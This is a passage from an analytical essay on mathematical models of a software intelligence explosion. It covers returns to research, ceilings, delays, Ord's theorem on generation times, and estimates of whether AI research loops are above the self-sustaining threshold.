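Most of the one-year result comes from the jump in speed at the moment of full automation. Suppose the growth rate jumped by Forethought's factor of 2 to 32 and then stayed constant for a year, with no ceiling. Making three years of progress in that year would require at least a 6-fold jump, and making ten years of progress would require at least a 20-fold jump. Forethought's distribution for the jump gives these chances of 60 and 17 per cent, almost the same as in the full simulation. Over a whole year, the runs that speed up and the runs that slow down roughly cancel out.

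The simulation gives a 41 per cent chance of three years of progress within four months and a 12 per cent chance of ten years. If growth stayed constant after the jump, those chances would be 21 per cent and zero, because even a 32-fold jump is too small to produce ten years of progress in that time. The feedback loop therefore matters most for the chance of a very fast burst, and such bursts come from runs in which r starts well above 1.

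Davidson and Houlden also tested a version in which developers must retrain their AI systems from scratch, so training must get faster as progress speeds up. Each time the pace of progress doubles, developers use one extra doubling of software to make training faster, so doubling the pace takes 1/ε + 1 software doublings instead of 1/ε. This makes little difference near the threshold, where, for example, 20 doublings become 21. The probabilities in Forethought's results change by about one percentage point at most. This version lets training time shrink without limit, which a real training process may not allow.

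### Whether r would fall in a straight line

The straight-line fall in r is a simplifying assumption, which Forethought says could be too aggressive or too conservative. Forethought's main argument for some decline is that returns to research are lower in most other fields than they have been in software, so software may become more like those fields as it matures.

The forecast uses the assumption twice. Forethought first estimates r at 1.7 from past data, then subtracts 0.5 for the decline it expects before full automation, which gives the median of 1.2. In the simulation, r then falls further. If r started at 1.7 with the same 36.5 doublings of room and a λ of 0.3, it would stay above 1 for 15 doublings, and growth would peak at 2.2 times its starting rate.

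With a straight line, the ceiling also starts to slow progress from the first doubling. If λ stays at 0.3, the difficulty β has to rise from 0.25 at the start to 0.5 halfway to the ceiling. Software at the halfway point could still improve more than 300,000-fold, yet each doubling would already make further progress harder by twice as much as it did at the start. That is plausible if researchers use up many separate sources of improvement one after another, but less plausible if the only obstacle is a single distant limit, such as the best possible learning algorithm.

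Ord describes another way to add a ceiling, modelled on the logistic curve. A second term in the equation reduces growth by an amount that is negligible at first and takes over later. One equation of this kind is

g = kA^ε(1 − A/K)

where K is the ceiling. Growth is fastest when A equals Kε/(1 + ε). With ε at 0.05, that is about 5 per cent of the ceiling, or 4.4 doublings below it. If the ceiling is again 11 orders of magnitude up, growth keeps accelerating for 32 doublings instead of six, and peaks at 2.9 times its starting rate instead of 1.14 times. With the same first doubling of 11.4 days, the peak comes after about seven and a half months, and software gets close to the ceiling within the year. In the straight-line version, it would still be several thousand times below the ceiling at that point.

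Both versions have the same starting r, λ and ceiling, so a forecaster who measured all three exactly would still need to know how returns change along the way to predict how far acceleration goes. Ord gives two reasons growth might slow. Systems might run out of room for improvement as they approach some ideal, which would slow growth mostly once they are close to it. Or they might become so large or complicated that further changes get harder, which could stop progress well before any ideal.

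Near the threshold, even the more favourable curve only about triples the growth rate over an improvement of several billionfold. The choice of curve has a larger effect when ε is larger, because the growth rate then has time to rise steeply before the ceiling starts to matter.

### Temporary growth spurts

Returns can also change because AI improves some parts of software much more easily than others. Cunningham and colleagues stress that a loop can meet the condition for self-sustaining acceleration and later fail it, because the elasticities in the condition can change. They expect this to produce "growth spurts", periods of acceleration that end when the easy improvements run out or another part of the process becomes the bottleneck.

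Their first example has two algorithms that a system must run, with efficiencies A₁ and A₂. If the computing costs add up, overall efficiency A satisfies

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Suppose that AI can improve only the second algorithm, and that this algorithm initially uses 90 of every 100 units of compute. Making it ten times more efficient cuts the total from 100 units to 19, so overall efficiency rises 5.3-fold. Making it a hundred times more efficient raises overall efficiency 9.2-fold. No improvement to the second algorithm could raise overall efficiency more than tenfold, because the first algorithm would still use 10 units.

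The feedback weakens as the second algorithm improves. A one per cent improvement in that algorithm raises overall efficiency by 0.9 per cent at the start, but by less than 0.1 per cent after the hundredfold improvement. Further improvements therefore speed up research less, even if AI remains just as good at making them. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the spurt stalls unless AI also begins to speed up work on the other component.

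If overall efficiency can rise at most tenfold, it can double only 3.3 times. In a loop with an ε of 0.05, growth would speed up by at most 12 per cent over those doublings, even if ε stayed constant. With an ε of 0.5, it could speed up about threefold. Acceleration during a tenfold gain would therefore be conspicuous only if the loop stayed far above the threshold throughout.

The second example is an algorithm close to its maximum efficiency. Kernels are the low-level programs that carry out calculations on a chip. If they already achieve 50 per cent of the chip's potential, no amount of research can make them more than twice as efficient. Other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may continue to do so. An AI system that was excellent at writing kernels and poor at everything else could speed up its own research once, by a limited amount.

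Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, for instance in making trained models run faster. They expect it to help less with designing new model architectures, which are expensive to test. Early acceleration would then occur in the parts of software where results are easiest to check, whether or not those parts have much room left for improvement.

The elasticities could also move the other way. As AI systems take over more research tasks, each improvement in them may add more to research than the last, and Cunningham and colleagues think the feedback has been strengthening recently. Progress in one component could also eventually remove the bottleneck in another, so that one spurt leads to the next. Software as a whole might then accelerate for much longer than any single component could, with ε rising and falling as different components speed up and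 slow down.

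## Checking whether the blow-up survives delays and other equations

The blow-up dates calculated so far depend on the value of r. They also assume that the growth rate g is a power of A and that every improvement speeds up research as soon as it exists. Ord relaxes each assumption in turn, with outside inputs fixed, and finds that software can grow faster than any exponential without becoming infinite at a finite date.

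### The blow-up integral

To test the first assumption, replace the power law with the general equation dA/dt = f(A), where f can be any rule that links the speed of progress to the software level. Software takes a time of dA/f(A) to climb from A to A + dA. Adding up these times over the whole climb gives

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity

Software blows up if this integral is finite and f(A) stays positive at every level from the starting one up. If f(A) fell to zero at some level, progress would stop there. For the power law f(A) = kA^(1+ε), the integral equals 1/(εg₀) when ε is positive, which is the blow-up time found earlier. When ε is zero or negative, the integral is infinite.

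This test is named after Osgood. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, use it to work out which limits on AI progress would rule out a blow-up. Suppose a regulation or physical constraint keeps dA/dt below some function a(A). If the integral of 1/a(A) is infinite, software cannot blow up. Any fixed cap on percentage growth therefore rules out a blow-up, but so do much looser caps that allow extremely fast growth.

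In terms of doublings, a blow-up occurs only if the doubling times add up to a finite total. At growth rate g, a doubling takes roughly 0.69/g. Under the power law, each doubling time is a fixed fraction of the one before, so the total is finite. If the growth rate instead rises in proportion to the number of doublings, and the first doubling takes a year, the next ones take 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year. The total then grows slowly but without limit, reaching 7.5 years after a thousand doublings and 14.4 after a million. If the growth rate rises with the square of the number of doublings, they take 1, 1/4, 1/9 and 1/16 of a year, and infinitely many fit into about 1.64 years.

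The number of doublings is proportional to log A, so these two cases correspond to f(A) = A log A and f(A) = A(log A)².

### Growth between exponential and hyperbolic

To solve dA/dt = A log A, let x be the natural logarithm of A. Since x rises at the rate (dA/dt)/A, the equation becomes dx/dt = x, so x grows exponentially and

A(t) = A₀^(e^t)

This is a double exponential, which eventually overtakes every ordinary exponential but is finite at every date. The starting level must be above 1, because log A is zero at A = 1 and growth never starts. The roboticist Hans Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, avoided this by using A(1 + log A), which gives A = exp(e^t − 1) from a start at 1. When he squared the factor 1 + log A, the solution became exp(t/(1 − t)), which is infinite at t = 1.

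The table compares three equations that start with the same growth rate, 0.05 per month, and the same acceleration, equivalent to an ε of 0.5. The power law is the 40-month example used earlier.

| Months | g = 0.05A^0.5 | g = 0.05(1 + ¼ log A)² | g = 0.05(1 + ½ log A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4-fold | 3.8-fold | 3.7-fold |
| 36 | 100-fold | 26-fold | 19-fold |
| 40 | infinite | 55-fold | 31-fold |
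| 60 | – | 160,000-fold | 1,100-fold |
| 80 | – | infinite | 350,000-fold |
| 120 | – | – | 4 × 10^16-fold |

After 20 months, the software levels in the three equations differ by less than 10 per cent. One equation then blows up at 40 months, another at 80 months, and the third never does. The integral depends on f at every level up to infinity, so faster growth in one range can offset slow growth in another. Ord concludes that returns measured over a finite range can neither confirm nor rule out a blow-up without a strong assumption about the form of f.

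A rising growth rate is therefore not enough to produce a blow-up. Ord gives the example of a quantity that grows by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after. If the pattern continues, it grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. It increases about 1,300-fold in a year and three-trillionfold in two, but never becomes infinite.

The dividing line between growth with and without a blow-up lies just above A log A. Multiplying A log A by log(log A) gives triple-exponential growth, and multiplying again by log(log(log A)) gives quadruple-exponential growth, both without a blow-up. Raising the last factor in any of these products to a power above 1 causes a blow-up.

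Small errors in f usually don't change the result of this test. If the true f always lies between half and twice the assumed one, the blow-up time changes by at most a factor of two, so the error can't change whether that time is finite. The small A² term that Growiec added to exponential growth is a different kind of error because it starts out negligible but eventually dominates the equation.

### Whether A log A is realistic

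Ord finds A log A plausible when the two factors have different causes. Suppose A is the number of AI researchers, and each one's contribution is proportional to log A because researchers benefit a little from one another's work. Total progress is then proportional to A log A.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil had made a similar argument in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*. He reasoned that a network of n users is worth about log n to each of them, and so n log n in total. He added this effect to an equation for the growth of knowledge W and got dW/dt = W + W log W, which is Moravec's equation. Kurzweil rejected the engineer Bob Metcalfe's better-known estimate that a network is worth n². That estimate would have given a W² term, which, unlike W log W, causes a blow-up.

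Kurzweil also cited figures in which computing power per dollar doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle and every year by the time he wrote. But in the same appendix he also derived a double exponential without any network effect, by assuming that spending on computing grows exponentially. That is the case of r = 1 with growing inputs, so the data cannot show that the logarithm belongs in the equation.

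His other reason was that infinite knowledge is hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy. This does not favour A log A much either, since the double exponential it produces also passes any finite limit, though later.

Ord thinks only a narrow range of equations lies between exponential growth and a blow-up, and he would treat it as little more than a footnote if it were the only way to avoid a blow-up. He thinks the time each improvement takes is a much stronger reason to expect growth that is faster than exponential but never blows up.

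### When each trip round the loop takes a fixed time

An AI system cannot help with research until someone has built it. Ord calls the time one cycle of the feedback loop takes the generation time, a term he borrows from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. The generation time may be seconds for an AI system that rewrites the instructions and tools around itself, months for a better training method, and decades for a new way of making chips.

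The step version of dA/dt = f(A) updates the software once per trip:

A_(n+1) = A_n + f(A_n)

Take f(A) = A² and start at A = 1. In the smooth equation, A becomes infinite after one unit of time. In the step version, if each trip takes one unit of time, A is only 2 after the first trip. It then reaches 6, 42, 1,806, about 3.3 million and, after the sixth trip, about ten trillion. The number of digits roughly doubles with each trip, so growth is close to doubly exponential. Even with f(A) = e^A, which produces a tower of exponentials one level taller with each trip, A never becomes infinite, because only finitely many trips fit before any given date and each adds a finite amount.

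This argument does not require a constant generation time. If every generation takes at least a day, for example, the software can never be more advanced than it would be if every generation took exactly a day.

A falling doubling time can hide this limit. Suppose each trip in the A² example takes three months. The average doubling time is 91 days during the first trip, 17 days during the fourth and 4 days during the sixth, and it keeps falling towards zero. Growth never blows up, because each trip still takes three months, though someone watching only the doubling time might expect it to.

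### Ord's theorem

A blow-up is possible in steps only if the generation time shrinks. Let T_n be the time taken by the nth trip and ΔA_n the gain in A from it. Ord's theorem says that A becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if

- the generation times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + ... add up to a finite total, and
- the gains ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + ... add up without bound.

He calls the first the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's paradoxes about infinitely many steps in a finite time.

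To prove this, suppose both conditions hold, so that the generation times add up to a finite t∞ and the gains add up without bound. Every trip finishes by t∞, so A passes every finite level before then and blows up at t∞. If the generation times have no finite total, only finitely many trips finish by any date, so A is finite at that date. If the total gain is bounded, A stays bounded however many trips take place.

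Meeting one condition can't make up for failing the other. Ord illustrates this with two extreme loops, which are easier to compare if the first trip takes 12 months in both and A starts at 1.

In the loop that fails to blow up, the nth trip takes 12/n months and multiplies A by 2^A. The first four trips take 12, 6, 4 and 3 months, and A goes from 1 to 2, 8, 2,048 and then roughly 10^620. There is still no blow-up, because the total time grows without limit as the trips continue.

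In the loop that passes, the nth trip takes 12/n^1.01 months and adds 1/n to A. The trip times add up to about 1,200 months, but the gains add up without limit, so A becomes infinite after about a century. A takes nearly nine years to reach 10.

Over the next few decades, the loop that does not blow up is far more alarming than the one that does. A forecaster who asks only whether a loop blows up would therefore rank the two in the wrong order for that period.

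Solomonoff's loop of ever-faster computers passes both conditions because each trip around the loop takes half as long as the last. According to Ord, Moravec later found that much slower improvement would be enough. The generation times have a finite total if the nth generation of machines is n² times as fast as the first, but not if it is only n times as fast.

### Delays in the research equation

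Delays can also go directly into the research equation. Li and colleagues suppose that improved software takes a time D to reach the AI researchers. Research labour then depends on the software of a time D ago, while the difficulty of further progress depends on the current level:

dA/dt = θ(cA(t − D))^λ A(t)^(1−β)

Any fixed delay, however short, provably removes the blow-up for every value of r. If the delay has length D, the software that existed at the start of any period of length D determines how much labour is available during it. That labour is finite, so with β above zero it can produce only a finite improvement. The same reasoning then applies to the next period.

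A delay changes the end of the curve much more than the early part. The table adds a three-month delay to the 40-month example, with λ = 1, β = 0.5 and fixed computing power. It assumes software was already growing at 0.05 per month before the start.

| Software improvement | Months without a delay | Months with a three-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 27 | 29 |
| 100-fold | 36 | 42 |
| 1,000-fold | 39 | 48 |
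| Millionfold | 40 | 56 |
| Infinite | 40 | never |

The simple formula is wrong by only about two months for the first tenfold improvement, but by well over a year for a millionfold improvement, and the error keeps growing.

Above the threshold in Li and colleagues' model, the logarithm of A eventually grows by a factor of r in each period D. If this already held when software was a million times better than at the start, then with an r of 1.2 and a delay of three months, software would be 16 million times better than at the start after three months and 440 million times better after six.

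Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, studies how quickly a small improvement spreads through a loop with a delay. He finds that the delay limits how fast improvements can amplify but does not move the threshold. Whether they amplify depends on a ratio of feedback to rising difficulty, which equals r in the software equation if each improvement's full benefit reaches the next system.

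Without a delay, the growth rate g rises at the proportional rate εg. In the notation used here, Burtsev's formula for a loop just above the threshold replaces this with approximately

εg/(1 + λgD)

When g is small, the delay hardly matters. As research gets faster, the rate of acceleration approaches a limit of (ln r)/D instead of rising indefinitely, because each trip around the feedback loop multiplies the effect of an improvement by at most r and takes at least a time D. With Burtsev's illustrative delay of half a year, the growth rate takes at least about 1.9 years to double if r is 1.2, and at least six months if r is 2.

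With Forethought's central values, software doubles every 11.4 days, λ is 0.3 and the delay is three months, so λgD is about 1.6. The growth rate then rises at less than half the pace that the equation without a delay predicts. A delay of ordinary length can therefore slow acceleration further near the threshold, where it is already slow.

The result of Li and colleagues does not cover a loop in which some improvements wait for a new training run while others, such as code that runs existing models more efficiently, take effect at once. Ord doubts that the fast improvements could sustain the process on their own. An AI system might repeatedly redesign the tools around itself in seconds, but he expects the gains to run out quickly if the underlying model never changes. If he is wrong, a long training time would not prevent very rapid acceleration.

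### How far training times could shrink

In the Forethought article, Eth and Davidson expect training to delay an intelligence explosion rather than prevent it. The most capable systems have an initial training phase of several months, but developers choose that length by weighing the value of finishing early against the cost of computing power. If progress were fast, a system that took months to train would soon be out of date, so developers would have a strong reason to use shorter runs.

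Better software would let developers shorten training runs. Eth and Davidson give the example of a 30-fold gain in training efficiency, which developers use to train three times faster and put the remaining tenfold gain into more capable systems. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes 90 per cent as long as the one before, infinitely many runs fit into 20 months. If each takes 75 per cent as long, they fit into eight. Either way, the generation times meet Ord's first condition.

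But any gain used to shorten training can't also be used to improve the systems. Eth and Davidson accept that keeping r above 1 might leave too little of the gains to make each run shorter than the last, and that alternatives to long training runs, such as better prompts and brief additional training, might not sustain progress.

With the division in their example, cutting a two-month training run to one day would take about 5.5 orders of magnitude of improvement in training efficiency. Cutting it to one hour would take nearly 10, and to one minute about 15. Forethought estimates that the total room for improvement is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, so on this division training times could fall from months to days or hours, but improvements would probably run out before a run took only a minute. Some steps in a training run must also happen in sequence, and extra efficiency may not shorten those.

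Davidson separately estimated the delay from retraining in *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a Forethought research note that he describes as rough. He compared two simple models, both with fixed total computing power. Better algorithms improve the AI researchers immediately in the first, while half the computing power goes to continually retraining them in the second. The table gives the months until software becomes infinite.

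| Doublings of software before the pace of research doubles | No retraining | First training run takes 30 days | First training run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Retraining makes the process two to three and a half times as long. The delay is greater when the first training run is longer, so a sudden breakthrough that leaves no time to shorten training would face more delay than gradual automation.

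All the dates in the table are finite, but the model's assumptions almost guarantee this. The AI researchers improve continuously as their training accumulates, so no minimum time has to pass before an improvement starts to help. By Ord's theorem, a model with a minimum training time would have no blow-up date. Davidson's figures are better read as estimates of how much retraining slows the process than as evidence that a blow-up would still happen despite retraining.

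### The path Ord considers plausible

Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. Each kind of improvement probably needs some minimum time, even if AI systems cut the current time by a large factor. He describes a path with four phases.

At first, people do the research and software grows exponentially at a human pace. As AI systems take over, the generation time falls and growth accelerates. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, growth becomes exponential again, at a much faster rate than before. Finally, software levels off as it approaches a ceiling.

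To see how the middle phases fit together, suppose that each generation of AI doubles the software level, the first takes two months, and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. This is equivalent to an ε of about 0.15. Without a minimum generation time, the software level becomes infinite after 20 months. If no generation can take less than a week, the minimum takes effect after about 18 months, when the software level is two million times its starting value. It then doubles every week. At 20 months, when it would have become infinite without the minimum, it is about a billion times its starting value.

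If software can improve only a millionfold before reaching its ceiling, growth goes almost directly from the acceleration phase to the plateau, and the one-week minimum never matters. The fast exponential phase appears only if generation times stop falling well before the software reaches its ceiling.

A minimum generation time is enough to rule out a blow-up, but it produces steady exponential growth only if each generation increases A by a constant proportion. Ord assumes this, as in the example, but acknowledges that other patterns of gains are possible. If each generation added a constant amount instead, growth would eventually become linear. If returns stayed above the threshold, each generation would add a larger proportion than the last, so growth would remain faster than exponential even at the minimum generation time, as it does in Li and colleagues' model.

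### Which measure becomes infinite

A blow-up in one measure of AI progress need not be a blow-up in another. For example, the Elo ratings of chess programs have risen roughly in a straight line. But an Elo rating is the logarithm of a measure of playing strength, and that underlying measure has grown exponentially.

Taking a logarithm can also make super-exponential growth disappear. If A follows dA/dt = A log A, then B = log A follows dB/dt = B, which is ordinary exponential growth. A blow-up is harder to remove. Under the power law, B follows

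dB/dt = ke^(εB)

The integral for this equation is 1/(εg₀), the same date as before. The dates must match because the logarithm of a quantity that grows without bound also grows without bound. Ord calls two measures similar if each grows without bound whenever the other does. If one of two similar measures blows up, the other always does so at the same time, even if growth beforehand is accelerating in only one of them.

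For software, the threshold r = 1 applies to A itself, so a forecaster who used the logarithm of A in the formulas could predict the wrong growth regime.

Some measures are not similar, including accuracy and the average time between failures. The average time between failures can follow a hyperbola without any feedback. Suppose a system makes 0.1 mistakes per hour and the rate falls in a straight line to zero over ten months. Its average time between failures is 10 hours at the start, 20 hours after five months and 100 hours after nine, and it becomes infinite after ten. This steady decline in errors produces the same curve as the solution for an ε of 1.

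Physicists distinguish between an infinity that comes from the choice of coordinates and one that no change of coordinates can remove. Ord applies this distinction to the time horizon, a widely used measure from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task at which a system succeeds half the time, counted in the time a skilled person would need. Ord takes an infinite time horizon to mean perfect reliability on tasks like those in the test, since a system that still made occasional mistakes would usually fail a long enough task. A system with an infinite time horizon might still learn slowly from experience or lack creativity. Ord also points out that the time horizon measures duration rather than speed, so even a very long one would not necessarily shorten the generation time.

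The opposite problem arises when a measure has a built-in maximum. Jafari and colleagues propose a standard capability scale based on how far a system's errors on a fixed set of tests have fallen towards the lowest achievable level. A system's score cannot rise once it reaches that level, so capability on this scale can never become infinite, whatever happens to the software. However, they also count an infinitely fast improvement at a finite capability level as a singularity.

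### What remains without a blow-up

Recursive self-improvement could still be fast under any of these results. Ord notes that AI could be dangerous even if it only sped up research tenfold without changing the shape of the growth curve. Each year would then bring as much progress as human researchers would make in a decade.

Burtsev's scenarios also combine a delay with very fast growth. He models two capability levels, broad competence and a much higher one for superintelligence, and assumes progress gets harder as systems approach a fixed limit. Without feedback from AI to research, the second level comes 72 years after the first. With the strongest feedback he considers, it comes about five and a half months after the first, even though each improvement takes six months to speed up further research. Most of the research gains had already entered the feedback loop before the first level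 was reached. Burtsev chose these values to illustrate the model, not to forecast dates.

The power law can also remain accurate over a useful range. In the 40-month example, a three-month delay moves the first hundredfold improvement from month 36 to month 42, but uncertainty about ε could easily cause a larger error. The formula becomes unreliable roughly when software starts to double in less time than the loop takes. With a three-month loop, a forecaster can use the formula when software doubles every year, but not when the formula predicts doubling every week.

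## Judging from data which side of the threshold a system is on

Forecasters can use data in two ways to judge which side of the threshold a system is on. They can estimate the returns to research, r, by comparing past research effort with the improvements it produced, or they can check whether progress is already speeding up. The first method works even before AI has taken over any research, but it assumes that past returns will continue afterwards. The second does not need that assumption, but progress can speed up for reasons unrelated to r. By December 2026, neither method had shown clearly which side of the threshold AI software was on.

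### Estimating r from past research

If research effort and software have both grown at steady rates, dividing software's growth rate by the growth rate of effort gives r. In 2024, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho used methods based on this relationship to study five kinds of software, and Epoch AI summarised the results.

The best data came from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers test proposed changes (patches) and estimate how much each update raises the program's Elo rating. Epoch AI converted these gains into the extra computing time that would have improved play by the same amount, and measured effort by the number of patch tests. This gave an r of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The 95 per cent range is roughly 0.54 to 1.12, and if the uncertainty follows a bell curve, there is about a 13 per cent chance that r is above 1.

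The other four areas were computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), linear programming and programs that solve logic puzzles known as SAT problems. For each of these, the researchers had only one average growth rate for software efficiency, and they measured effort by counting the authors who published relevant work. They started with a wide range of possible values for r and updated it using that growth rate. All four median estimates of r were above 1. For computer vision, the median was about 1.4, with a 5th to 95th percentile range of 0.8 to 2.4.

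The ranges for chess and vision both include 1, so neither result shows which side of the threshold even these older kinds of software are on. Epoch AI gives more weight to Stockfish because a single growth rate cannot be used to test whether the equation fits. Nor can a single growth rate be used to estimate λ separately, which forecasters need to do to predict how quickly growth would change.

Some of these series also measure the wrong kind of efficiency. The threshold at r = 1 applies when A is the amount of AI research that fixed hardware can do. The vision data measure how much compute it takes to train a system, and the reinforcement learning data measure how much experience a system needs. Halving the compute needed for training does not by itself let the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so an r of 1.4 for training efficiency does not show that the loop would accelerate.

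Epoch AI adds that hardware and software have historically improved at similar rates, perhaps because faster hardware lets researchers try more complex ideas. If so, these estimates overstate researchers' contribution, because some of the gains came from computing power. If labour and experiments contributed equally and grew at the same pace, an estimated r of 1.4 would fall to 0.7 once computing power stopped growing, unless better software also reduced the computing power each experiment needed.

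### A calibration from September 2026

Cunningham and colleagues have since made an estimate for current AI systems. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into one score. They calculate that AI progress becomes self-sustaining if each additional ECI point raises research productivity by at least 15 per cent. They estimate that the actual figure has averaged about 9 per cent since early 2025 and has been rising.

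The 15 per cent figure comes from tracing how one doubling of software efficiency feeds back into research effort. Across existing models, ECI rises by about 4.5 points each time the computing power used for training doubles, and Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling software efficiency has the same effect. They also set r to 1, because software efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling each year. At the threshold, a gain of 4.5 points must therefore double research effort. This means effort must grow by about 15 per cent per point as a continuous rate, or nearly 17 per cent if each point's gain compounds on the last.

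The 9 per cent figure comes from comparing two Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside its first coding agent. At that time, studies had not shown that AI made engineers more productive, and one influential study found that it slowed them down. Anthropic staff later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent per point. At that rate, each doubling of software leads to only about 0.56 of a further doubling.

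The fourfold figure is one of the weakest inputs. It comes from a survey, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would mean only 2 to 4 per cent per point. Research also needs experiments, so making staff four times as productive does not quadruple research effort. If labour and experiments matter equally, effort doubles, and the 9 per cent falls to about 4 per cent.

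The assumption that r is 1 is just as uncertain, because estimates of software progress vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues use a 2024 estimate by Ho and co-authors that software efficiency triples each year. They also cite estimates ranging from 2.5-fold a year for pretraining (the first stage of training) at the largest scales to tenfold a year for the whole development process. The table recalculates the threshold for these values, assuming research effort still triples each year.

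| Yearly growth in software efficiency | r | Research productivity gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

With the tenfold estimate, the observed 9 per cent would already be above the threshold. Faster growth in research effort would instead raise the threshold. If effort had grown tenfold a year while software tripled, r would be 0.48 and the threshold would be 32 per cent. Effort may well be growing faster than the calibration assumes, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. There are no public data on how much AI companies spend on running AI for research.

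Dividing the two growth rates is also exact only if software's growth rate g is constant. In general, the research equation gives

r = g/g_E + a/(βg_E)

where g_E is the growth rate of research effort and a is the proportional rate at which g itself is rising. If software and effort both triple each year, g rises by 20 per cent a year and β is 0.5, the true r is 1.33 instead of 1. The simple ratio therefore underestimates r during an acceleration, when forecasters most need to know it.

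Estimates of r also depend on what is counted as effort. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), Patel and Han trained small models using different combinations of training methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times for better methods. If AI companies obtained better data partly by paying outside suppliers, a calculation that counts only researchers and chips leaves out part of the effort and overestimates r.

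A further problem is that some methods help mainly at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, imagines a method that improves efficiency by 10 per cent in small training runs but fourfold in runs 100,000 times larger. Crediting research with the full fourfold gain would overstate what it could achieve with fixed computing power. Davidson expects the error to be small in practice, because AI companies probably measure progress every few months, too short a time for scale to change much.

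Cunningham and colleagues use a second method to estimate how much research effort each ECI point adds. Earlier studies of the trade-off between better models and more copies suggest that one point is equivalent to about 15 to 30 per cent more AI labour. If companies divide their budgets efficiently, total research effort rises by that percentage multiplied by the share of research spending that goes on running AI. With r at 1, crossing the threshold would require a share of about half if a point adds the equivalent of 30 per cent more labour, and more than the whole budget if it adds 15 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues think the actual share is probably still low, so the loop is also below the threshold by this estimate, although the inputs are old and come from separate studies.

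The 9 per cent is an average since early 2025, and the most recent models may add more per point. By autumn 2026, Anthropic staff were informally reporting a productivity gain of about 12 times from internal models (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Going from 4 times to 12 times would mean more than 15 per cent per point if the newer models scored less than about seven points higher. If experiments matter as much as labour, the gap would have to be less than about three and a half points for the same result. On these figures, the loop could have been close to the threshold by then, but both productivity gains are self-reported estimates.

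### Looking for acceleration in OpenAI's loss record

The second method is to look for acceleration directly. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining teaches a model to predict text, and the loss measures how badly the model predicts it.

In an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code (*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026). Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or seven times as fast. The ratio depends on how the lines are fitted, and METR's range is four to ten times, according to a Swedish news report by Techkoll (*METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet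 och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

Standard scaling laws, which describe how loss falls as computing power grows, would have predicted a slowdown. Under these laws, loss falls seven times as fast only if effective computing power (software efficiency multiplied by training computing power) grows at least seven times as fast. If it had previously tripled each year, it would now have to grow about 2,000-fold a year. A more plausible explanation is that pretraining had been unusually slow before 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later.

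AI systems improved greatly during those years through training stages after pretraining. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve problems and write code. Loss may therefore have fallen faster partly because OpenAI had started improving pretraining again.

Techkoll reports that METR found no matching speed-up in two broader measures of capability, ECI and METR's own index. METR suggests that models also differ in how well they use a longer written answer to work through a problem, and getting better at this can raise test scores without lowering the loss much.

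The record may be unreliable. OpenAI acknowledges that its test sample is small, and Mowshowitz notes that the figures may not correct for a change in how the models split text into tokens. He doubts that the acceleration is a measurement artefact, but says Ord is concerned that it might be. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December. According to Techkoll, METR finds that Anthropic's loss also appears to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly, and that the two companies' figures can't be compared directly because they use different data.

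### Why progress might have sped up

Even a real acceleration need not mean that r is above 1. The growth-rate equation shows why. Let U be the fraction of available AI labour that research can put to use, which rises as AI takes over more tasks, and let u be its proportional growth rate. Leaving out human researchers for simplicity, research effort is E = UcA, and

(dg/dt)/g = λn + λu + εg

The three terms are the effects of growing computing power, a rising share of automated research, and the feedback loop itself. An observed acceleration measures only their sum. If r is below 1, the feedback term is negative, but the other two can still outweigh it for years.

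| Explanation | Term | When the acceleration ends | Data that would test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing inputs | λn | When computing power stops growing | Computing power for training and experiments; research staff |
| A rising share of automated research | λu | When AI can do all the research | Share of research done by AI; productivity with each new model |
| r above 1 | εg | When r falls or a delay or ceiling takes over | Growth rate at successive software levels, with the other two held steady |

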